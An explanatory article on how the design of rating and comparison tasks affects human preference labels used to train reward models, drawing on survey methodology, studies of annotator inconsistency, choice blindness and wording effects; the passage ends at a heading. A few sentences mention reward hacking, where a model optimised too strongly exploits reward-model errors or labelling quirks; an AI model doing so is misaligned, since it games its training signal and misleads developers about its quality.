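# How the design of rating and comparison tasks affects the human feedback used to train reward models

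## How do human judgements become a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mainly the language models behind chatbots, to produce outputs that people judge to be good. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tact of a refusal. Annotators, usually paid, read a model's responses and record which ones they find better. Developers then use these records to train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a single score, with higher scores for the responses people preferred. Finally, the language model generates responses to new prompts, and developers train it to produce responses that score highly.

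Like a questionnaire, an annotation task presents a question, some material to read and a fixed set of answers. Survey researchers have studied for decades how the form of a question affects the answers. They call a change in the answers a response effect when it comes from the way of asking rather than from the subject. A reward model learns only from the recorded answers, so it cannot independently separate response effects from people's opinions. How much these effects influence the trained model depends on how the answers are processed after annotators give them.

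### One label from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a nine-year-old why the sky is blue. The model generates two responses. Response A is four plain sentences long and skips the physics. Response B is correct in every detail, but it is three paragraphs long and uses the word "wavelength". An annotator chooses A after half a minute of doubt. This adds a record to the training data containing the prompt and both responses, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected. The record does not include the annotator's reason or doubt.

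OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, set the pattern for training language models with human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked model-generated responses to another set of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. In the third stage, which used no human labels, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to raise the scores. A penalty kept the language model close to the stage-one model, because a model optimised too strongly for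 the score ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

The click on A therefore shifts the scores of responses that no annotator will ever read, including responses about volcanoes or tax returns, to the extent that the reward model generalises from it.

A simpler way to optimise is best-of-N, which means generating N responses to a prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers trained their chat model on responses picked this way and added PPO only for the later versions. They also repeated the whole loop, collecting new comparisons every week on outputs of their latest models, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

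Developers often buy the labels from vendors. Nathan Lambert, who has commissioned such data for the AI company Hugging Face, describes the process in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed written instructions. The vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones. A contract of about $500,000 is considered small.

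### What annotators see

Companies seldom publish much about this part of their work. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to produce them. The best-documented commercial interfaces date from 2022 and 2023 and are now outdated, but developers still reduce most judgements to a winner and a loser before training, as they did then.

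InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking saves labour because an ordering of four responses yields six pairs for comparison, and an ordering of nine yields 36. However, pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all rankings together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, memorising its examples and doing worse on new ones. They had to process all pairs from one ranking as a unit instead. The labelers also rated the overall quality of responses from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response gave harmful advice. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings and used the ratings to evaluate models.

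In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers write to a model about anything they liked. At each turn, workers chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. For a second dataset, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Workers gave their preferences on an eight-point scale with no middle, so they could not declare a tie. Anthropic then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, however strong the preference. It left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the workers' intuitions. In a later check, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

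For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt, chose one of two responses and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. They had to choose a winner even when unsure. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Unlike Anthropic, it used the degrees of preference in training.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an academic dataset designed to keep more of the information that a binary label loses. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each opening prompt produced up to four responses, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider position as a number from 1 to 100 but never showed it, because seeing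 the number for one response can anchor the rating of the next. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a response good.

A slider leaves room for subjectivity and records how strongly someone prefers a response. Researchers can also convert ratings into rankings later, but they can't convert rankings into ratings. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that placing a response on a long scale takes more thought than picking a winner, which adds noise to each person's scores, and that two people may not mean the same thing by a score of 70. They paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, and they told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly to reduce participants' fatigue.

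Ordinary users now supply judgements too. ChatGPT has shown users two answers and asked them to choose one. Other products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. Arena, a public site for comparing models, lets visitors declare a tie.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores, the reward gap, into the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other:

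$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If they are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, from 1/(1 + 0.37). That rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these predictions, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. OpenAI set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores until the answers the contractors wrote averaged 0.

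Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to find scores from recorded choices. For each pair, the current scores imply a probability for the annotator's choice, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose that A currently leads by 1 in the example of the two answers about the sky. The annotator's click on A had a 73% chance, so the loss is about 0.31. A click on B would have produced a loss of about 1.31 and pushed the scores about 2.7 times as hard. Over many labels, the scores settle where the predicted shares match the observed ones. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A and 27 choose B, the best-fitting gap is almost exactly 1.

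The gap between the scores for A and B reflects how consistently people choose A, not how strongly they prefer it. A hundred annotators who all find A slightly better will drive the gap far above 1, while an even split between people who love A and people who love B leaves it at 0. Meta partly remedied this by using annotators' degrees of preference in the *Llama 2* loss. Training subtracts a margin from the gap, large for pairs with a clear winner and small for near-ties, so a clear winner has to lead by more before the loss becomes small. The margin improved the accuracy of the helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs whose responses differed clearly.

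The formula also makes assumptions about the annotator. It assumes that each response has one fixed worth, the same for every annotator on every day, and that choices vary at random, but less so as the gap in worth between two responses grows. It ignores everything else, including a response's position on the screen, the wording of the question and the hour of the shift. Score gaps must also add up, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A has to beat C 88% of the time. The basic formula doesn't allow ties, though extended versions do. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that real preferences break nearly all of these assumptions. He says they drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the material is complex, and have several dimensions that one number cannot capture.

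The formula still predicts workers' choices rather well. Bai and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by reward gap and counted how often workers had chosen the higher-scoring reply. For reward models trained on helpfulness data alone, the results were very close to the formula's predictions. For models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, the formula slightly underestimated how often workers chose the higher-scoring reply. Meta's results are also consistent with the formula. Its helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice for 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs labelled "significantly better", but for only 54.7% of those labelled "negligibly better/unsure".

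These checks support the assumptions behind the formula less than they seem to, because they compare predictions with more labels from the same kind of annotator using the same kind of screen. If the wording of the question leads everyone to favour longer replies, the test labels will favour them too, and a reward model that has learned this bias will still appear well calibrated.

### How people answer a question

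Survey methodology, the study of how to collect answers from people, offers a fuller account of how a person answers a question. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) explain this account to AI researchers in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, drawing on the work of Roger Tourangeau and others. In this account, answering can involve four mental steps: understanding the question, retrieving relevant information, integrating that information into a judgement, and mapping the judgement onto one of the options.

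The person comparing the two answers about the sky has to understand the prompt, both responses and the instruction to pick the better one. This is harder than it sounds, because "better" could mean better for the child, for the parent who typed the prompt or for a physics teacher. InstructGPT's labelers had to infer what an unknown user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers may sometimes have been wrong. The labelers also applied different standards at different stages of the project, putting helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

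Retrieval means searching memory. Just as a survey respondent tries to recall their last visit to a doctor, the annotator recalls what they know about light and about nine-year-olds. An annotator who has forgotten the physics will not notice what A leaves out. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work.

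During integration, the annotator weighs B's accuracy against A's suitability for a child. During mapping, they convert that judgement into an answer the interface allows. "A, I suppose, for a nine-year-old" becomes "slightly better" on Meta's scale, a point just on A's side of the centre on Anthropic's, and perhaps 74 against 61 on PRISM's slider. People also move back and forth between the steps. For example, seeing an "unsure" option may lead an annotator to reread B.

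Judging responses carefully takes effort, and people reduce it by satisficing, which means giving a good enough answer instead of finding the best one. A satisficing annotator might read only the opening of each response, or choose the longer one because length is easy to see. Jon Krosnick, who brought the idea into survey research in 1991, argued that satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the person's ability and motivation to do it fall.

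Labelling tasks can be difficult, and annotators can lack the ability or motivation to do them well. Long and similar responses make the task harder, and the average example in Meta's data was about 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the conversation. Ability depends on whether the annotator knows the subject. Workers paid a fixed sum per task earn more per hour by finishing quickly. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, a freelancing platform where they could pay by the hour, but workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total.

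### Reliability and validity

Researchers judge a measurement by its reliability, which is whether it gives the same result when repeated, and its validity, which is whether it measures what its users want to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

Labelling projects usually report a kind of reliability called inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different people give the same answer to the same item. It was 72.6% among the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data. Test-retest agreement is how often one person gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions. Neither figure establishes validity, and satisficing can raise both. For example, annotators who all pick the longer response without reading will agree perfectly.

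In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early RLHF paper, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) had the same workforce label the training data and judge the finished models, which they called "perilous". A good result shows that the model has fitted those people's judgements, but not that the judgements capture what matters. Training also rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

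A small experiment in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) illustrates how hard it is to establish validity. Together, 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of responses twice, once by rating each response separately and once by choosing between the two. Agreement between students was similar in both formats, at 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. But the scores that the same students gave to the same pairs in the two formats correlated at only 0.55. The formats seem about equally reliable but may measure somewhat different things, and agreement figures can't be used to tell which format better reflects the quality of a response.

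### Labelling as a kind of survey

The four steps and the idea of satisficing come from research on questionnaires, so how well they apply to labelling depends on how similar it is to answering a questionnaire. Eckman and colleagues argue that the two have a lot in common. A labelling task looks like a web survey, with prompts and closed answer options, and it can also ask for facts (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or opinions (which response is more helpful?). Both need answers that reflect people's real judgements, from people who represent the relevant population.

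Labelling tasks differ from surveys, however. A survey has a fixed set of varied questions, whereas an annotator answers nearly the same question repeatedly until they decide to stop, so they may improve with practice or get bored. Survey respondents mostly answer questions about themselves, while annotators mostly judge other things. Preference labels fall in between, because annotators are judging a text but often giving a personal opinion. Pollsters want to estimate figures for a population, such as the proportion of adults without health insurance, while developers want patterns that predict labels for cases nobody has judged. A biased survey question distorts the figure for that question, but a reward model learns a bias that runs through many labels and applies it to every later response.

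Eckman and colleagues therefore conclude that AI developers should design and test labelling tasks as carefully as survey researchers design questionnaires, and should publish the wording, the instructions and details of who did the labelling. Much of their paper consists of hypotheses, and they acknowledge that research on many of them is missing. The clearest support they cite is a 2023 experiment by Kern and colleagues, in which annotators marked tweets as hate speech or as offensive language. Annotators who answered the two questions on separate screens applied each label more often than those who answered them on one screen, and models trained on the two-screen labels performed better. This is good evidence that layout can affect labels, but the annotators made yes-or-no judgements of tweets, which is a different task from choosing between two chatbot answers.

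### Human preference data in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. In AI feedback, a model compares the responses instead. With a rubric, a person or, often, another model grades a response against a written list of criteria. Checkable rewards need no judge of quality, because a program can test whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

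Company documents show that human judgements are still part of training. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning but does not give the human share. It adds that chats on which users leave feedback, such as a click on the thumbs buttons, may be used in training. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers an earlier generation of its models, lists human-preference data in the post-training dataset. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how business customers can tune Gemini models on their own pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses. OpenAI, meanwhile, described GPT-6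 Astra as its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Rubrics and preferences are the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where no program can check the answer, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares them. Developers also use human preferences to produce rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), general human-written rubrics predicted which of two research reports people preferred at close to chance. A model trained on human preferences wrote a separate rubric for each query, and those rubrics predicted the preference about 65% of the time.

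AI judges also have this problem, because they have learned from human text and human labels. Eckman and colleagues point to studies in which language models show many of the same response biases as people. Checkable rewards remove the annotator, but mainly from questions with a right answer. People still have to judge tone, clarity and taste, and in surveys, context shifts answers to opinion questions like these more than answers to factual ones.

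## Do annotators have a preference to report?

A comparison task records a choice even when the annotator thinks neither response is better. Meta and Anthropic both required annotators to pick a winner, so people with no preference had to choose anyway. Others may form a preference only while they are answering, and form a different one next time. Researchers can't detect either problem from a single label, so they ask the same person the same question again.

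### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed the answers that the same sample of Americans gave to the same questions about government policy in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when tossing a coin would have produced 10. The passage of time did not explain the changes, because people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the older answers should have been a worse predictor.

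Converse proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion on an issue and everyone else answers at random. If 6 people in 20 have fixed opinions and the other 14 guess, 7 of the guessers will repeat themselves by luck, so 13 of the 20 will give the same answer twice. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, on which he estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had real views. The fit was somewhat worse for other issues, probably because a few people had genuinely changed their minds. Survey researchers call answers from people with no opinion "non-attitudes".

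Critics blamed the questions instead. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviews the dispute and quotes Christopher Achen's verdict that the error came mainly from the survey instruments rather than the respondents. Converse had partly anticipated this objection. He found that when people had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews, their answers to the standard question on it were much more stable, almost as stable as party loyalty. Bad wording should have made their answers unstable too, although people who care about an issue may be better at working out what a vague question means.

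Non-attitudes can be systematic. According to Smith, between 26% and 31% of a national sample offered opinions on two extremely obscure laws, and a third of a sample from the Cincinnati area took sides on a law that did not exist. Many were making an inference. For example, one of the obscure laws, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation, but some respondents supported it because its name suggested a measure against inflation, and they would probably have done so again a year later. Similarly, an annotator who knows no contract law could very consistently prefer whichever answer cites more statutes. Smith concluded that there is probably a continuum from non-attitudes through loose, changeable views to settled ones.

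### Opinions formed while answering

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct a preference while answering instead of looking up one they already have. His evidence includes experiments in which logically equivalent questions get systematically different answers. For example, people choose one option over another but put a higher value on the one they rejected. Suppose an annotator compares the two explanations of why the sky is blue just after reading several prompts from children. The word "wavelength" in B will stand out, and the annotator will choose A. After an hour of correcting factual errors, the same annotator may notice what A leaves out and choose B just as sincerely.

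The two theories make different predictions about repeated answers. People who guess at random agree with themselves at the rate expected by chance, however long the interval and whatever changes on the screen. People who construct a preference should repeat it when the same considerations come to mind, and should switch in a predictable direction when the wording or layout brings different considerations to mind. They may also switch because time has passed. In experiments by Simon and colleagues (2008), people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but returned to their starting point within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes.

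Consistent answers do not prove that someone had a preference beforehand either. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed that arbitrary numbers, in some cases taken from a person's social security number, strongly influenced how much people said familiar products were worth. Their later valuations were consistent with the first ones, and they valued clearly better products more highly. An annotator might likewise settle on an arbitrary standard in the first ten minutes of a job and apply it consistently to the next 500 pairs.

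### One "Hello", three scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to AI feedback in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They searched two datasets for annotators who contradicted themselves: PRISM, with its slider scores from 1 to 100, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

To find near-repeats, the researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts and lower for less similar ones. They paired items rated by the same annotator if the prompts' similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores.

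By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. One PRISM participant gave the same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100. The prompt was "Hello" and the response was "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

The overall rates are less informative than they look. PRISM participants scored responses, not prompts, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, participants gave different scores to different responses, as the task asked. In a robustness check, the same paper counts 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same 0.9 threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. Many of these pairs may be competing responses to one opening prompt, which the participant was supposed to tell apart. The paper does not reconcile the two counts, and neither measures how often people contradict themselves.

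PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of those pairs deserved different scores. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. A 0 for the second request is hard to defend, but annotators on average also rated the first one 15 points higher, and some may have thought ignoring alarms sounded more like sabotage.

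For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the annotator, prompt, response and model were the same but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. They attributed four to confusion or careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the 57% does not apply to annotations in general, or even to repeated annotations. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate a base rate.

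The classification also depended on the researchers' sense of what people could have preferences about. They could not think of a reason to prefer one score over another for a greeting or a thank-you, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies of that kind as non-attitudes. They classified most inconsistencies on value-laden questions, such as whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, as constructed preferences. The finding that the type of content predicts the type of inconsistency is therefore largely a result of how the researchers classified the inconsistencies.

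Even the ratings for "Hello" have other explanations. The participant may have thought the greeting was fine every time, without knowing what score a fine greeting deserves. Four of the paper's published examples include a score of exactly 50, around the middle of the slider, where someone with no strong reaction might leave it. The time between ratings is also unclear. Participants wrote their own prompts, and one repeated prompt thanks the model for its investing advice. It seems unlikely that someone typed this in two separate conversations and received the same reply word for word. Some duplicates may have appeared together on one screen, in which case they reveal little about stability over time.

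### Who counts as inconsistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the labels that a developer would use. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator on each theme with at least five prompts:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of the same annotator's ratings}}$$

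A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than those above the median. Removing the high-inconsistency annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts.

However, this ratio doesn't use repeated questions. An annotator who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm gets a lower ratio than one who gives 90 to a request for methods and 20 to a request for warning signs, even though the second annotator may be reading more carefully. The link between consistency and strictness could therefore come partly from the measure itself.

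The researchers simulated panels of five drawn from only half of the annotators and compared their verdicts with those of panels drawn from all annotators. The verdict changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. Some changes would happen with any smaller group of annotators, and the researchers do not report a comparison with a randomly chosen half, which would show how many come from chance. The result is good evidence that verdicts on some prompts depend on who sits on a small panel, but weaker evidence that the more consistent annotators have real opinions and the others do not. The researchers leave open whether removing any annotators would improve a reward model.

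Most annotators' ratios were still below 1, so their ratings followed the content of the prompts to some degree. There was no separate cluster of bad annotators, and neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted who would be inconsistent.

### Would annotators notice a swapped choice?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a trick from psychology to test how firmly people hold to their choices. In the original experiments on "choice blindness", people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice, and most did not notice the swap.

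Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. After some of the choices, Wu showed one response on a new page under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. On four of the 20 trials, this was the response the participant had rejected. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people reported none.

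The written justifications are more revealing than the 91%. AI raters, whose classifications Wu then had checked by hand, sorted them by which response they described:

| What the justification described | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participant said that the response was not the one they chose | 18 | 9% |
| The response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 42 | 21% |
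| Neither, only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

In one of the 42 cases, a participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by referring to Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. By contrast, in the 69 combinations of participant and pair in the second row, participants justified their original choice while looking at a different text, which suggests that they remembered their reasons and barely read the page. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so participants sometimes notice a swap without reporting it.

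The swap also came after participants had made their choice. In ordinary annotation, the first click is the label, and nothing in this experiment shows that it was wrong. A person can compare two texts carefully, choose the better one and forget it a few seconds later, especially after 15 similar pairs. Many of the pairs were probably hard to choose between, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both responses visible, which would make a swap easier to spot.

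The experiment gives developers a reason to distrust written explanations. If people will sincerely explain a choice they did not make, a plausible explanation is poor evidence that they had a good reason for their actual choice. To learn whether a choice is stable, a researcher has to show the annotator both responses again and ask for a new decision.

### Asking again three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, on whether people prefer responses from an assistant that remembers things about them. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They could say that either response was much better or slightly better, or that the two were about the same.

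Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, a test-retest agreement of 68%. Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs where they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly" better.

This study is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable, although it makes sense that they would be. The difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points even if all 75 judgements are treated as independent, which they may not be because they came from only ten people. On the same assumption, the overall agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. The researchers nevertheless relied on the difference when they decided to train and test their reward model only on "much better"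 pairs.

The 68% looks close to the 65% that Converse found among voters, but chance agreement was lower in the memory study. Converse's figure counts which of two sides people took, whereas the memory study also counted a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a disagreement. Participants called about 18% of all pairs a tie, so a person answering at random with that many ties would repeat an initial preference only about 41% of the time. However, the conditions favoured stability, because people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences.

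Larger tests of preference labels are hard to find. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice, and Wu lists test-retest stability as a subject for future work. Studies of related tasks give mixed results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. Every repeat was within one point of the original rating. This consistency is impressive, but similarity is easier to judge than quality, and on a preference scale a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

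Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but often labeled the segments differently. A study of one reader can't establish a general rule, but the result fits the idea that people are more consistent about what is in a text than about how to interpret it.

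Results pooled over many people can be stable even when individuals' answers are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Averaging largely cancels out random changes of mind, but it does not remove a bias that most annotators share.

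### Can an unstable choice still be useful?

An annotator who changes their answer may still have a weak preference. Suppose someone would choose A over B on 80% of occasions. Two of their answers will match if both are A (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are B (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so their test-retest agreement will be 68%, the same as in the memory study. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this kind of variation and converts the 80% into a reward gap of about 1.4. According to Smith's review, Pierce and Rose argued similarly in 1974 that voters' underlying attitudes were stable and their answers varied around them.

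Non-attitudes can produce the same figure. If annotators were certain about 36% of pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, they would also agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.32). A good reward model would then score the two responses far apart for some pairs and equally for most. One repeat cannot distinguish these possibilities, but many repeats could. Over ten rounds, annotators who are either certain or guessing would give the same answer every time for about 36% of pairs, while annotators who choose their preferred response 80% of the time would do so for about 11%.

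Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on weak preferences can be reasonable, but they object to treating all unstable answers as weak preferences. An annotator with a non-attitude has no preference to estimate, and some answers change for reasons that a reward model should not learn, such as the order of the responses.

Converse asked voters about policies that many had never thought about, and their answers were less stable on foreign aid than on jobs and school desegregation. Annotators have an easier task because both texts are on the screen and they only need to compare them. When one explanation of why the sky is blue is clear and the other is garbled, most people can form a real preference by reading them. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many such judgements probably reflect stable preferences.

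They are more worried about political neutrality, harmfulness and emotional support, where annotators have to decide what a good response would be before they can say which one comes closer. These judgements are more like answers to survey questions about unfamiliar policies. The 75 repeats in the memory study cannot show how much less stable such judgements are, because participants chose which answer to their own everyday queries they would rather receive.

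## How much does wording matter?

When people work out a preference while answering a question, the question's wording can influence that preference. Survey researchers measure this influence with split-ballot experiments, which give random halves of a sample different wordings of the same question. Because the halves are random, a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the wording rather than from differences between the groups.

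### Forbidding and not allowing

In the best-known split-ballot experiment, from 1941, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and asked others whether it should forbid them. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% said the speeches should not be allowed, but 54% said they should be forbidden. About 21% would apparently have said no to both questions, even though not allowing something seems to be the same as forbidding it.

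Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, report that the effect reappeared in 36 replications across ten countries and seven languages, published in 2014. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, report that a meta-analysis of experiments with "forbid" and "allow" found a large average effect, but one that varied so much that some studies would find the opposite.

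Smaller changes of wording can matter too. In a 1974 telephone survey, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked whether someone who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion should be "allowed to speak". For half the sample, they changed this to "allowed the freedom to speak", and support rose from 65.8% to 71.7%. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The extra words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. The researchers suggest that the extra words raise support only where people especially value freedom. Eleven countries are too few to rule out other explanations, but the result suggests that when a project has annotators from many countries, a loaded word in the instructions may sway some of them but not others.

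The wording changes in these two experiments probably affect different steps of answering. Rugg thought that "forbid" "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). If so, the word changes people's judgement by bringing a new consideration to mind. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether the difference arises in the judgement or later, when people translate it into an answer. Her later experiments, in *The meanings of "yes" and "no"*, suggested the later step. People hold similar attitudes whichever question they get, but "yes, forbid it" sounds stronger than "no, don't allow it", so mild opponents answer no to both. She concluded that the two questions are equally valid. The effect of adding "the freedom" is harder to explain this way, because yes and no mean the same thing in both versions.

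Wording can shift the standard annotators apply or change what they consider, and these two effects have different consequences for a reward model. Suppose some annotators answer "Is this response harmful?" and others answer "Is this response safe?" A borderline response might get a "no" to both, so the proportion of responses labelled harmful would depend on the question, even if everyone agreed on which responses were worse. Comparing two responses largely avoids this problem because the annotator applies the same standard to both. But a word that brings new considerations to mind, such as "accurate", can still change which response the annotator prefers.

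### Judging a text people have just read

Most wording experiments concern public policy. Kamoen and colleagues studied a task closer to annotation, in which people had to form an opinion on the spot about something they had never seen before. In 12 experiments, 1,619 Dutch speakers each read a text, such as a leaflet about organ donation, and then rated its quality, mostly on seven-point scales. Some rated how far they agreed that the text was, for example, "personal", others rated how far they agreed that it was "impersonal", and in all but one experiment a third group placed it on a scale running from one word to the other.

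People judged the texts more favourably when the question used the negative word. On average, they rated a text as 0.59 points more personal when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. The researchers found a reliable difference for five of the 13 word pairs: personal/impersonal, inviting/reluctant, appealing/distant, simple/complicated and expert/amateur. For the other eight, including clear/unclear and logical/illogical, the difference was too small or too variable to establish, although the average difference was in the same direction for all 13 pairs.

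The results also varied a lot between experiments. For personal/impersonal, the researchers expected about 80% of new studies to find a difference between 0.45 points in the opposite direction and 1.63 points in the usual direction. A developer therefore can't correct for negative wording by subtracting a standard amount. It is safer to keep the same wording throughout a project and not compare, say, one model's "unhelpfulness" scores with another's "helpfulness" scores.

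### The tendency to agree

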